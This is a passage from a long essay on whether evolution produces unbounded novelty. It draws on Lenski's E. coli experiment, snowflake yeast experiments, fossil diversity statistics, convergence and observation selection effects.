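A₀ and A₁ are the numbers of evolved cells at the start and end, and B₀ and B₁ are those of the reference strain. If the evolved cells double 7.5 times in a day while the ancestor doubles 4.4 times, w is about 1.7. Starting from equal numbers, the evolved cells would make up about 89% of the cells in the flask after that day.

Wiser and Lenski (2015) explain in *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* that the method gets worse as the bacteria become fitter, because the weaker competitor becomes too rare to count precisely. For later generations, Lenski and his colleagues therefore used a competitor from generation 40,000. This works only if fitness is transitive, meaning that C's advantage over A follows from C's advantage over B and B's over A. The side-blotched lizards would not meet this condition. Arjan de Visser and Lenski ran hundreds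 of competitions among 21 samples taken from one of the flasks at different times and found no significant departure from transitivity. A single ranking seems to work well for that population, as it did for microbes competing for one food in the tank.

### A curve without a ceiling

In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski asked whether fitness in the flasks was approaching a limit. They fitted two curves to measurements from the first 50,000 generations, where t is the number of generations:

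- The hyperbola, w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431), levels off just above 1.70.
- The power law, w = (1 + 0.00515t)^0.095, rises more and more slowly but never levels off.

The hyperbola and the power law both fitted well, but the power law fitted much better. When Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski used only the first 20,000 generations to predict the rest, the hyperbola's predictions were too low and the power law's were accurate. The two formulas' predictions eventually move far apart when extended to later generations.

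| Generation | Fitness on the hyperbola | Fitness on the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1 million | 1.70 | 2.25 |
| 100 million | 1.70 | 3.49 |

Lenski and colleagues then tested the prediction with more than 1,100 new competitions among samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. Average fitness rose in all nine populations they could test. The bacteria gained 5.1% in fitness over those 20,000 generations, compared with the 3.9% predicted by the power law and the 1.3% predicted by the hyperbola. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, summarised on the LTEE's website, Tanush Jagdish also found that fitness kept rising in a population that had already adapted for more than 30,000 generations.

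Two processes can explain why progress slows without stopping. A helpful mutation tends to add less to a cell that is already fit, which geneticists call diminishing-returns epistasis. Helpful mutations also compete with one another, because these bacteria reproduce asexually and cannot combine two good mutations that arise in different cells, so one lineage has to beat the other. Lenski's essay *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a simple model with both processes produces a power law.

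The power law has no upper limit, but that doesn't show that the bacteria's fitness can increase forever. Under this law, doubling the fitness reached at generation 60,000 would take until about generation 89 million, or some 37,000 years at the laboratory's pace. Each further doubling would take about 1,500 times as long as all the progress before it. Eventually the curve would require cells to divide faster than chemistry allows. But Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski found that, even millions of generations ahead, it predicts only growth rates that some bacteria already achieve in good conditions, so any physical limit may be too distant to affect the experiment.

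A power law can also fit the bacterial data better than one curve with a ceiling without ruling out other such curves. A curve with a higher ceiling, approached more slowly, might look much the same over 60,000 generations. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing rise in fitness, taken alone, does little to distinguish between rival explanations, including some in which mutations do not directly alter one another's effects. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* reached a similar result for yeast experiments lasting about 500 generations. The power law was the most probable model, but the data could not reject any of the competing models. There is strong evidence that the bacteria have not yet reached a limit, but much weaker evidence that no limit exists.

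### Getting better at the same life

Many of the changes that Michigan State University describes made the cells better at the way of life they already had. The cells became larger, and the regulation of their DNA coiling changed. The ancestor took about an hour to start growing after each transfer, but its descendants start almost at once. New mutations appeared throughout the experiment, but changes like these brought very few new ways of life.

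Fitness can rise steadily without any new kind of organism appearing. Bacteria might keep evolving to divide slightly faster, much as a program can keep adding ones to a string. Wiser (2015) found the same power law in Avida, a computer world of self-copying programs, even in its simplest environment.

The populations also differ in how easily they keep improving. One population, Ara+1, had the lowest fitness of the nine at every test from generation 40,000 to 60,000 and gained the least, 2.5%. Under diminishing returns, the least fit population would be expected to gain the most, because it should have more room to improve. Ara+1 had picked up an unusual number of mutations from a mobile piece of DNA that copies itself into new places. A 2021 study by Jessika Consuegra and colleagues, summarised by the LTEE, found that early insertions had helped the bacteria but suggested that they had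 also prevented some later improvements. Selection acted only on the mutations' effects at the time, so their effect on later improvement did not influence whether they spread.

### The flask that learned to eat citrate

The medium also contains citrate, which Lenski included to help the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* can normally use citrate as food only when there is no oxygen, and the shaking flasks have plenty, so for 15 years the bacteria couldn't eat it. Then in 2003, after about 31,000 generations, some cells in one flask began to eat the citrate. The flask held far more citrate than glucose, so the liquid became visibly cloudier as the new type spread.

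Lenski's student Zachary Blount wanted to know whether citrate use came from a rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or whether earlier changes had made it more likely. In experiments reported in 2008, he, Christina Borland and Lenski revived bacteria frozen at different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. Citrate use reappeared only in replays that started from later samples, the earliest from about generation 20,000. Some earlier change had therefore made citrate use more likely to evolve, but not inevitable, since most replays from the later samples did not evolve it either.

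In 2012 Blount and colleagues traced the genetic steps, which they grouped into three stages:

1. Earlier mutations made it possible, or at least easier, for citrate use to evolve.
2. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA containing *citT*, the gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell. The new copy landed beside a switch that is on when oxygen is present, so the cell could now take up a little citrate in the flask.
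3. Further mutations, including extra copies of the rearranged DNA, turned this feeble ability into a useful one.

In the decisive step, a duplication put an existing gene under the control of a new genetic switch, much like the duplication and reuse of genes in the history of colour vision. This also opened a niche that no other type in the flask could use. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, report that the citrate users came to dominate their population and then diversified. They also argue that the lineage had to keep its potential for citrate use until competition eased. Mutations with large benefits were common in the first 2,000 generations or so, and a cell that could barely use citrate might have lost to a rival that had just become much better at using glucose.

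Critics dispute how much the long wait reveals. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, point out that no other flask has produced citrate users in roughly another 20 years. But in 2016 they and Dustin Van Hofwegen showed that *E. coli* can evolve the ability far sooner under conditions that directly reward citrate use. Their result doesn't contradict Blount's replays, which concerned the chances under Lenski's routine of supplying glucose every morning. It does suggest that selecting for citrate use is a better way to get bacteria that eat citrate than waiting for open-ended evolution. A direct objective works well when it rewards each step towards the goal, which the closeness score in a deceptive maze does not do.

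The fitness curve, the experiment's best-known graph, captures little of what evolved and leaves out even the most striking novelty, the use of citrate. Lenski and colleagues excluded the citrate flask from their later measurements because the new type's success depends so much on how crowded the flask is and what else lives there.

### How the bacteria change their own environment

The researchers repeat the same routine every day, but conditions inside a flask change from hour to hour. In the morning glucose is available, and cells that start quickly and grow fast do well. Later the glucose is gone, and cells that can survive on what remains have the advantage. Cells growing on glucose also leak by-products such as acetate, which other cells can eat. The environment E in the invasion equation therefore includes the time of day, the leftover nutrients and the other types of bacteria, none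 of which the experimenters hold fixed.

In one flask this led to a division of labour. According to *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs*, researchers noticed by accident that some of its bacteria formed large colonies and others small ones. The large-colony type grows faster on glucose, while the small-colony type does better on the leftovers. The two have lived together for thousands of generations, and both have continued to evolve. Like the imagined glucose and acetate strains, each has an advantage when it is rare, so no single ranking fits them.

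Lenski's group had expected each beneficial mutation to drive its competitors extinct, and for a long time this flask looked like an exception. In 2017 Benjamin Good and colleagues sequenced DNA from the frozen samples of all twelve populations. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* reports that in some flasks, separate branches of the family tree had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations while new mutations kept spreading through each branch. Branches competing for exactly the same resources should not coexist for so long, so they probably occupy different niches. Direct tests have confirmed this kind of frequency dependence in only a few cases.

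The niches for bacteria that live on other cells' leftovers are a better example of open-ended evolution than citrate use, because the bacteria created them. Citrate was there from the start, but no cell could specialize in leftovers until others were producing enough of them. New branches are slow to appear, however. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* puts the average wait in the LTEE at about 16,000 generations, or more than six years. Branches that coexist stably may not be typical of laboratory evolution either. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* also found slowing fitness gains and a steady supply of new mutations, but its results cast doubt on whether stable coexistence is general.

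Lenski and colleagues make a good case that the bacteria's continued gains in fitness are better explained by adaptation to constant conditions, such as the glucose, the temperature and the daily transfer, than by coexisting bacteria adapting to one another. The bacteria have gained steadily against a strain frozen tens of thousands of generations ago. Adaptations to today's neighbours should help against those neighbours, but there is no reason to expect them to help against that strain. Adaptation to the constant conditions has kept producing small improvements, but most of the new ways of life have come from changes the bacteria made to their environment.

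In a 2025 preprint listed by the LTEE project, Doha Chihoub and colleagues followed the effects of particular mutations over 15,000 generations of adaptation. Both helpful and harmful mutations came to matter less in the familiar medium, but the same mutations had larger and more widespread effects in new environments. If this holds generally, a well-adapted population can look increasingly uniform while becoming more likely to produce unusual forms when its surroundings change.

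### Yeast with an explicit objective

Baker's yeast normally lives as single cells. In snowflake yeast, a mutation that disables the gene *ACE2* leaves each new cell attached to its mother, and the cells form a branching cluster. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* reports that such clusters can evolve from single cells in as little as seven days. When a cluster becomes too crowded, a branch snaps off and grows into a new cluster, so both the clusters and their cells reproduce.

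William Ratcliff's laboratory started a long experiment with snowflake yeast in 2018 and named it after Lenski's. *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues, 2023) describes 15 populations. Five could not use oxygen, five lived on glucose and could use oxygen, and five lived on glycerol, which they could use only with oxygen. After each growth period of about 24 hours, the researchers let the yeast settle and transferred those that sank fastest, raising the required speed as the experiment went on.

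Larger clusters sink faster, so this procedure ranks them by size. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that the procedure selects directly on size and is not meant to imitate any particular pressure in nature. Size is the part of fitness that the experimenters chose, but the yeast also have to grow well during the day.

After 600 days, or about 3,000 generations, all five populations that could not use oxygen had evolved clusters visible to the naked eye.

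| | Ancestor | After 600 days without oxygen use |
|---|---|---|
| Average cluster radius | 16 micrometres | 434 micrometres |
| Cells in a cluster | about 100 | about 450,000 |
| Length of a cell divided by its width | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Energy a cubic metre could absorb before breaking | as little as 8.9 joules | more than 600,000 joules |

The clusters had grown about 20,000-fold in volume, and their material had gone from weaker than gelatin to about as strong and tough as wood. When Bozdag and colleagues mixed the evolved yeast with their ancestor in roughly equal numbers, the evolved type made up 99.9% of the mixture after three days.

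At first the clusters grew larger because their cells grew longer. Long cells pack less tightly, so they push against one another less and the branches last longer before they snap. Longer cells could increase cluster size only up to a point. Once the cells were about twice as long as they were wide, the clusters became more densely packed, contrary to what a model of simple branching predicted. Electron microscope images showed that the packing was denser because the branches had wrapped around one another. When a branch broke, its neighbours now held it in place.

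To check that the clusters were not just sticking together, Bozdag and colleagues grew red and green versions of the same evolved yeast in one flask. None of the 70 clusters they examined contained both colours. They also found that tangling alone can hold a cluster together. When they first let the two versions grow into each other on a solid surface, 31 of 101 clusters still contained both colours after two rounds in liquid, compared with 1 of 110 for the ancestor.

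The experimenters selected yeast for how fast they sank and had not thought of rewarding tangled branches. The branches evolved anyway, and they held the body together in a new way that helped it sink faster. This counts against the strong claim that a search with an explicit objective can only refine what it already has.

### The same objective with different results

How much novelty the yeast evolved depended heavily on factors other than the objective. The populations that could use oxygen faced the same selection for 600 days, yet the radius of their clusters less than doubled. Oxygen gave each cell more energy but could not reach far into a large cluster, so the inner cells got too little. Yeast that did not use oxygen did not have this disadvantage at larger sizes, which explains the different outcomes.

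How the cells hold together also mattered. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compares snowflake yeast with floc yeast, whose separate cells stick to one another. Under the same selection, floc yeast reached visible size very easily, probably by becoming stickier. Snowflake yeast took 400 to 600 transfers and needed looser packing, stronger bonds between cells and tangled branches. This suggests that an objective encourages invention only when no easier solution is available.

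A strong objective can make evolution effective, but it can also lead different species to the same solution. Wang, Driscoll and Travisano (2024), in *Genomic sequencing reveals convergent adaptation during experimental evolution*, selected for fast settling in a yeast whose lineage split from that of baker's yeast more than 100 million years ago. The yeast became multicellular through mutations in *ACE2* or in one other gene.

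### A doubled genome

Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, followed ten of the populations to day 1,000, about 5,000 generations. The ancestor had two copies of each chromosome. Within 50 days, cells with about four copies had become dominant in all ten populations, and they remained dominant for the other 950 days. This was unexpected because yeast with four copies had usually returned to two within a few hundred generations in earlier laboratory experiments.

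The doubled genome lasted because it made cells larger and longer, which made clusters larger. When Tong and colleagues engineered the doubling in otherwise similar yeast, selection for settling raised the share of the doubled type from 53% to 82% in three days. They also reversed the selection by growing the evolved yeast on a solid surface, where smaller clusters do better. After 70 days, 22 of 40 populations had lost some of their extra DNA, and nine of those had returned to roughly the ancestor's amount of DNA.

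In the five populations that could use oxygen, the doubling alone could account for the whole increase in cluster size over 1,000 days. Cluster size largely levelled off after day 200, even though the experimenters would have rewarded any further increase. An objective with no maximum score therefore doesn't guarantee endless progress, because the organisms may have no way to improve without losing more than they gain.

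In the populations that could not use oxygen, clusters kept getting larger. Many of the cells gained or lost individual chromosomes. Tong and colleagues think this played a key part in the evolution of visible clusters. If so, a change that selection favoured for its immediate effect on size also gave the yeast new kinds of variation. The result was still a larger cluster, and the extra variation had not produced a different way of life.

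### Counting what was new

How much novelty these experiments produced depends on what we count. Both produced new mutations throughout, and fitness under the chosen conditions rose a great deal in both. The best example of a new structure or mechanism is the yeast's tangled branches, and another is the bacteria's new switch for *citT*. The bacteria also produced new niches, one by gaining access to citrate and several more by dividing up glucose and its by-products. These studies report no new niches in the yeast. Its clusters became enormous, but they still consisted of one basic kind of cell, lived on the same food and reproduced by breaking apart.

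Critics of objectives have to accept that yeast evolved a new way of building a body under an objective imposed by hand, with no attempt to reward originality. The bacteria don't offer much support for search without objectives either. Nobody ranked them, but most of their evolution still consisted of getting better at growing on glucose, because they were still competing for a single food.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which kind of selection is more creative. The bacteria have had many more generations, and the yeast started with a multicellular form that was easy to build on. A fairer test would use the same organism and food, and vary only whether the researchers ranked the organisms.

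### Why twelve flasks are not a planet

Lenski designed his experiment to be simple. Lenski and colleagues explain that the low level of glucose keeps the bacteria and their by-products sparse, so the bacteria have fewer opportunities to affect one another. The flasks also contain no predators or parasites, receive no immigrants and offer few places to hide. This simplicity makes the experiment easy to interpret, but it removes much of what seems to have driven novelty in nature. It is therefore hard to conclude from a shortage of new niches in the flasks that they are scarce elsewhere, or from sustained improvement on glucose that a whole biosphere will keep producing novelty.

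Twelve populations are also too few to measure how often major innovations occur. The experiment has produced one case of citrate use in about 930,000 flask-generations, a total that adds up the generations in every flask but counts the citrate flask only until its innovation. If such innovations occurred at random at a constant rate, the usual 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about one in 170,000 flask-generations to one in 37 million. The replays show that the rate wasn't constant, because it depended on what had evolved before. Repeating the experiment with a thousand flasks would give a much better estimate for citrate use, but it would still be little help in estimating the chance of something as rare as the first eukaryotic cell.

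## Whether life's novelty is unbounded

Fossils record more than half a billion years of animal life across a whole planet, and so offer a much broader test of novelty than twelve flasks of bacteria. Both replies to the critic depend on an unending supply of new kinds of organism with new ways of life. But some kinds of novelty could run out while others continue. For example, life might keep producing new species of beetle long after it had produced its last new body plan.

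### Counting what lasts

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a set of statistics that work for both fossils and computer programs. The researcher first chooses which components to count, such as genes, species or families (groups of related species, like the cats). Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every unit of time it exists. The idea is that useful innovations tend to persist, so a high count is a sign of adaptation. Four quantities follow:

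- Diversity is the number of components present.
- Total activity is the sum of their counters.
- Mean activity is total activity divided by diversity.
- New activity adds up only the counters that have just become high enough to suggest adaptation, and divides by diversity.

Suppose three families are alive, aged 80, 50 and 5 million years. Diversity is 3, total activity is 135 and mean activity is 45. If only the youngest family counts as new, new activity is about 1.7.

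Some components last a long time by luck. To account for this, Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" alongside the simulation, a second population in which births and deaths happen at the same moments as in the first, but to individuals picked at random. Usefulness doesn't affect survival in the shadow, so any activity in the real run beyond the shadow's is evidence of adaptation. In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon points out that a shadow gradually drifts away from the population it copies, and so resets the shadow at regular intervals.

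After this correction, every system that Bedau and colleagues had studied fell into one of three classes.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero |
| Bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded |
| Unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded |

They applied the statistics to two lists of fossil families, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and the other of 3,358 marine animal families. In both, the number of families climbed despite mass extinctions, new families kept appearing, and mean activity stayed within limits. They therefore put the biosphere in the unbounded class. None of their software runs fell in that class, though some later programs have done better, including the one in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026).

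### Problems with the fossil result

The fossil data had no shadow, and Bedau and colleagues argue that it didn't need one, because a badly adapted family would probably die out before it left any fossils. Channon, in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, calls this reasoning generally accepted. It gives us good reason to think the families in the record were reasonably well adapted, but it doesn't show that the longest-lasting families were better adapted than the others. A shadow would help to test that.

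A random process could produce the same pattern. Suppose that in each million years every family has a 1.5% chance of producing another and a 1% chance of dying out. After 540 million years, 100 families would become about 1,500 on average. New families would keep appearing, and the average age of living families would settle at about 67 million years. Without a shadow, this process would count as unbounded under the statistics, even though no family was better adapted than any other. Van Valen's finding that old lineages are just as likely to die out as young ones fits such a process as well as it fits the Red Queen.

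The result also depends heavily on diversity, the number of families, which is the only one of the four statistics not affected by how long families have lasted. In an earlier analysis of the same fossils, *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997) found that mean activity rose into the Permian period, which ended about 252 million years ago, and then showed no further trend. Total activity has grown since then mainly because there are more families.

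Counting families can miss important changes. For example, the giant panda belongs to the bear family, so its switch to eating bamboo adds nothing to the count. López-Díaz and colleagues similarly object that the statistics do not reflect new functions acquired by existing components, and that the choice of components is arbitrary.

The formal definition of "unbounded" is also odd. Bedau and colleagues call a quantity f unbounded if

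limit, as t goes to infinity, of (highest value of f up to time t) / t > 0

To count as unbounded, a quantity must keep growing at least in proportion to time. The position of the random walker in Gould's argument has no upper limit, but its expected value grows only as the square root of the number of steps, so it counts as bounded. The fitness of Lenski's bacteria would also count as bounded, even if it followed the power law forever. Nobody can check this condition directly, because it concerns an infinite future.

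In the 1997 paper, Bedau and colleagues acknowledge that the fossil curve resembles the early stage of one of their simulations, which later levelled off. Life may also be at an early stage and eventually run short of space or energy. They doubt this, because organisms that occupy new niches seem to create more niches. Since matter is finite, Channon takes "unbounded" diversity to mean only that the limit makes no practical difference or that life hasn't reached it yet.

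### Is there a ceiling on the number of species?

The rise in the number of families may be partly an illusion. Palaeontologists have more fossils from recent periods than from older ones, so recent life looks more varied. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which they call the "pull of the present".

Palaeontologists try to correct for the uneven fossil record by comparing similar samples from each period. If one period has left 10,000 fossils and another 1,000, they can draw 1,000 at random from the larger collection before counting species. But *Trophic and tectonic limits to the global increase of marine invertebrate diversity* explains that a fixed number of fossils tends to miss rare species. A newer method, shareholder quorum subsampling, instead aims for samples whose species make up the same share of each period's finds.

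Such corrections can greatly change estimates of past diversity. In 2008 John Alroy and colleagues analysed records representing 3.5 million specimens of marine invertebrates. Using standardised sampling, they found only a modest rise in diversity over the past 145 million years, where older methods had shown a steep one. They found no clear trend after the middle of the Cretaceous, about 100 million years ago. They estimated that diversity in the past 23 million years was less than twice its level some 400 million years ago.

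In 2015 *The American Naturalist* published a pair of papers on whether diversity has a limit. Daniel Rabosky and Allen Hurlbert argued that ecological limits largely determine how many species a continent holds. Larger, warmer and more productive regions have more species, diversity stays roughly level over long periods, and it responds in predictable ways to mass extinctions and major innovations. These patterns make sense if new species are less likely to become established as a region fills up.

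Luke Harmon and Susan Harrison replied that the fossil evidence for such limits was weak and inconsistent, and that communities of organisms are nearly always open to newcomers. New Zealand, for example, has about 2,000 native species of vascular plant, and roughly as many introduced species now grow wild there, yet very few of the natives have died out. This shows that the islands had room for plants that had already evolved elsewhere, but not that evolution would have filled that room or that all the natives will survive in the long run.

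Later studies have not settled the dispute. *Post-extinction recovery of the Phanerozoic oceans and biodiversity hotspots* (2022) models marine invertebrates with a logistic curve, on which growth slows as diversity D approaches a ceiling K:

growth rate of D = rD(1 − D/K)

Here r is the growth rate when there is plenty of room. At a tenth of the ceiling, diversity still grows at 90% of that rate, so the ceiling hardly slows it. In the model, less than 2% of the shallow sea area over the continents came close to its ceiling at any time in the past half billion years or so. This is evidence that diversity in most of the oceans was far below its ceiling, but not that it has no ceiling, because the equation assumes one.

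Most diversity curves rely on marine fossils because sediment usually settles near where the animals lived, as *Variations in climate habitability parameters and their effect on Earth's biosphere* notes. *Diversity Evolution* reports that the palaeontologist Michael Benton considers the trend on land more typical of life, since land animals are much more diverse. But the land record is less complete, and corrections matter there too. *Controlling for the species-area effect supports constrained long-term Mesozoic terrestrial vertebrate diversification* (2017) corrected for uneven sampling and for the size of the area the fossils came from, and found that the estimated number of species rose by only 44% over 186 million years. At that rate, diversity would take about 350 million years to double, and the trend is too weak to distinguish from no trend.

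The choice of correction can determine the result. According to *Biotic and environmental dynamics through the Late Jurassic–Early Cretaceous transition*, several of Alroy's analyses showed a drop in marine diversity about 145 million years ago, but another showed none. In *Taxonomic and ecologic transitions in Triassic marine bivalve communities* (2025), the raw count of clams and their relatives in South China rises during one stage of the Triassic, while the corrected count falls.

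Comparing the ages and species counts of groups of organisms is an unreliable way to test, without fossils, whether diversity keeps growing. Older groups should have more species if it does, but groups can also shrink. More than 1,000 species of trilobite probably lived at the same time during the Ordovician period, and none are alive today. *Ecological and biogeographic drivers of biodiversity cannot be resolved* (2021) concludes that the ages and sizes of groups can't settle what controls diversity.

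The outcome matters less to the two replies than it might seem, though. A ceiling on the number of species alive at once doesn't prevent new species from appearing. If the Earth could hold only ten million species, and each lasted five million years on average, two million new ones would still evolve every million years, replacing those that went extinct. Similarly, systems in Bedau and colleagues' bounded class keep producing new adaptive components, even though the number present at any time stops growing. Most new species also live much as their close relatives do, so even an endless supply of them wouldn't establish the kind of novelty that the replies depend on.

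### Body plans

Body plans are the best evidence that one kind of novelty has nearly stopped appearing. Zoologists divide animals into about 35 phyla, such as arthropods, molluscs and chordates (the phylum that includes vertebrates), largely by how their bodies are organised. Nearly every phylum with a good fossil record had appeared by the end of the Cambrian period, about 485 million years ago. The main possible exception is the bryozoans, tiny colonial animals whose oldest undisputed fossils are slightly younger. In 2021 researchers reported a Cambrian bryozoan, but in 2023 another team reinterpreted the fossil as a seaweed.

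Competition may help explain the lack of new phyla, since the first animals had few competitors and later ones had many. But the end-Permian extinction killed perhaps 80% or more of marine species, and palaeontologists know of no new phylum that followed. Enough species may have survived to refill the main ways of life. Alternatively, the genes that lay out an animal's body early in development may have become so interdependent that most large changes to them were fatal.

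The way biologists classify animals also exaggerates the contrast. A phylum is a deep branch of the family tree, and a branch looks deep only after a long time. If mammals survive and diversify for another 500 million years, a future zoologist might well call them a phylum. Plants also started later, and flowering plants, which some botanists rank as a division (the plant equivalent of a phylum), appeared more than 300 million years after the Cambrian.

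Researchers can avoid relying on taxonomic ranks by measuring how much animals' bodies differ. In 2013, Martin Hughes, Sylvain Gerber and Matthew Wills did this for 98 groups of animals and found that groups not cut short by a mass extinction tended to reach their greatest variety of form relatively early. However, in 2018 Bradley Deline and colleagues compared body plans across the whole animal kingdom, and their results suggested that fundamental innovation was not confined to the kingdom's early history. Animals may therefore still be evolving very different bodies, although new phyla have become rare or stopped appearing.

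### Size and complexity

The history of body size shows that a long pause in evolution need not be permanent. In 2009 Jonathan Payne and colleagues compiled the sizes of the largest known organisms from different periods. Maximum volume increased by a factor of about 10¹⁶ over about 3.5 billion years. Most of the increase came in two steps of about a millionfold each, the first with the eukaryotic cell about 1.9 billion years ago and the second with large multicellular bodies between 600 and 450 million years ago. Maximum size changed relatively little for about a billion years between the two steps, so anyone examining the record 700 million years ago could reasonably have concluded that life had reached its maximum size.

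Each step followed a rise in oxygen. But within a given kind of body, size often reaches a limit. Felisa Smith and colleagues found in 2010 that the largest land mammals grew rapidly after the dinosaurs died out but levelled off after about 25 million years. Weight is one reason for these limits. An animal twice as long, wide and tall weighs eight times as much, but its leg bones have only four times the cross-section to support it.

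Whether complexity is still increasing depends on what one counts. Channon notes that a tiny roundworm, a mouse and a human all have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. The roundworm has about 1,000 cells and the human tens of trillions, so the number of genes is a poor measure of how complicated a body is. The number of levels of organisation has increased more clearly, but through only a handful of major transitions. Packard and colleagues report that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought these transitions might easily not have happened and that there may be no more.

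### New ways of life

Ways of life matter most for both replies, and the evidence of continuing novelty is stronger for them. In 2007 Richard Bambach, Andrew Bush and Douglas Erwin sorted marine animals by where they live relative to the seabed, how they move and how they feed. Each of these has six options, which gives 216 possible combinations. They then counted how many combinations were in use by animals at different times.

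| Time | Used by animals with hard parts | Used by all known animals |
|---|---|---|
| Ediacaran, just before the Cambrian | 2 | 12 at most |
| Early and middle Cambrian | 19 | 30 |
| Late Ordovician | 30 | – |
| Today | 62 | 92 |

The column for animals with hard parts gives the fairer comparison, because soft bodies rarely fossilise. In that column, the number of ways of life among marine animals has doubled since the late Ordovician, about 450 million years ago, while the number of phyla has not grown nearly as fast. But new ways of life have appeared more slowly since then, about one every 14 million years, compared with one every five or six million years between the Cambrian and the late Ordovician.

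The number of species is a poor guide to this kind of novelty. *Taxonomic and ecologic transitions in Triassic marine bivalve communities* found that species numbers and ways of life followed different trends. In South China, bivalves added two new ways of life during the middle and late Triassic, while the number of species fluctuated.

A scheme with 216 boxes can't show that ways of life are unbounded, because the count can't exceed 216. It also misses any way of life that the boxes don't describe, such as living inside another animal's swim bladder. Packard and colleagues describe the same problem in statistical tests of open-endedness in general.

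New niches still appear, and organisms still evolve to use them. In 2016 Japanese researchers described a bacterium that lives on PET, the plastic used in drinks bottles. Chemists first made PET in the 1940s, and the enzymes the bacterium uses to digest it probably evolved from ones that broke down similar natural substances. This is a small change compared with the origin of animals, but no organism could have lived this way a century ago.

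### Convergence

Separate lineages often evolve similar solutions, which biologists call convergence. This may mean that there are only a few solutions to find. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved powered flight separately. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with lenses, although their last common ancestor had at most a very simple eye. More than 60 groups of plants independently evolved C4 photosynthesis, which concentrates carbon dioxide inside the leaf and saves water in hot places. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues from many such cases that few designs are workable and that something like human intelligence was almost bound to evolve.

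The usual reply is that many important innovations seem to have happened only once, including the eukaryotic cell, the splitting of water in photosynthesis and human language. The biologist Jonathan Losos adds smaller cases, such as the platypus, which has no close counterpart elsewhere. But an innovation can look unique because evidence of similar ones has disappeared. In 2006 Geerat Vermeij compared 23 supposedly unique innovations with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. The supposedly unique ones were generally older, so any parallels have had longer to disappear without trace.

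Statistics offers a rough way to weigh repeats against one-offs. The Good–Turing rule, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total observations

Vermeij's 23 unique innovations account for 23 observations, and the 55 repeated ones for at least 110. The chance that the next innovation would be new is then at most 23/133, or about 17%. This is not a forecast, because Vermeij's list is not a random sample and its ancient innovations reflect conditions that no longer exist. But it shows that frequent repetition is compatible with a steady supply of new kinds of innovation.

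Novelty can continue without end even if each innovation is less likely to be new than the last. If the first innovation were certain to be new, the second had a chance of 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, the expected number of kinds would grow without limit, though it would reach only about 14 after a million innovations. Convergence is therefore good evidence that some problems have few good solutions, but weak evidence that evolution will run out of new problems.

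How convergent two traits are also depends on how closely one looks. Vertebrate and octopus eyes both focus light, so someone interested in that function will see one invention made twice. Someone interested in how eyes develop will see two inventions, because the light-sensitive cells point away from the incoming light in vertebrates and towards it in octopuses.

### Four billion years is not for ever

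A finite record can't rule out a later end to novelty. A long record makes an early end less likely, but it offers only limited reassurance. If novelty had the same small chance of ending for good every year, and lasted only 1.3 billion years on average, it would still have a 5% chance of lasting four billion years.

Life on Earth probably won't keep producing new forms forever, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably make the planet too hot for animals and plants within one or two billion years. People who claim that life's novelty is unbounded presumably mean that evolution would keep producing new forms for as long as conditions allowed. That may well be true, but we can't test it with fossils.

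Inferring from a long pause that novelty has ended is no safer. Perhaps no new animal phylum has appeared for nearly 500 million years, but maximum body size stayed fairly steady for twice as long before it rose a millionfold. The record supports a more modest version of the shared premise: new ways of life have kept appearing for as long as animals have existed, with no clear sign that they have stopped. If evolution has a hidden objective, this refutes the claim that such objectives soon end novelty, but not the claim that they eventually do.

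### Why our own history may mislead us

People can study the history of life only on a planet where that history produced people. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examine how it affects the argument that engineers should be able to produce intelligence because evolution did. However unlikely intelligent life is, anyone who asks whether it evolved on their own planet will find that it did, just as a survey of lottery winners would find only winning tickets.

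The effect can even make a series of flukes look like steady progress. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter considered what would happen if intelligence required several unlikely steps in order. Suppose there are three, each of which takes 50 billion years on average, and that a planet stays habitable for five billion. The chance that all three happen in time is about

(5/50)³ / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1/6,000

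On the rare planets where all the steps occur, they will on average be spread fairly evenly, about 1.25 billion years apart. The gaps would be about the same if each step were expected to take 500 billion years, although success would then be a thousand times rarer. So the fairly regular arrival of major innovations on Earth doesn't show that any of them was easy.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Suppose intelligent life evolves on one suitable planet in a thousand according to one theory, and on one in a trillion according to another. If the universe has enough planets, both theories predict that someone will exist and see a history that led to them. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is then little evidence for one theory over the other. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers exist, so they should favour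 the first theory by a billion to one. Shulman and Bostrom show that the strength of the evolutionary argument depends partly on which assumption one accepts.

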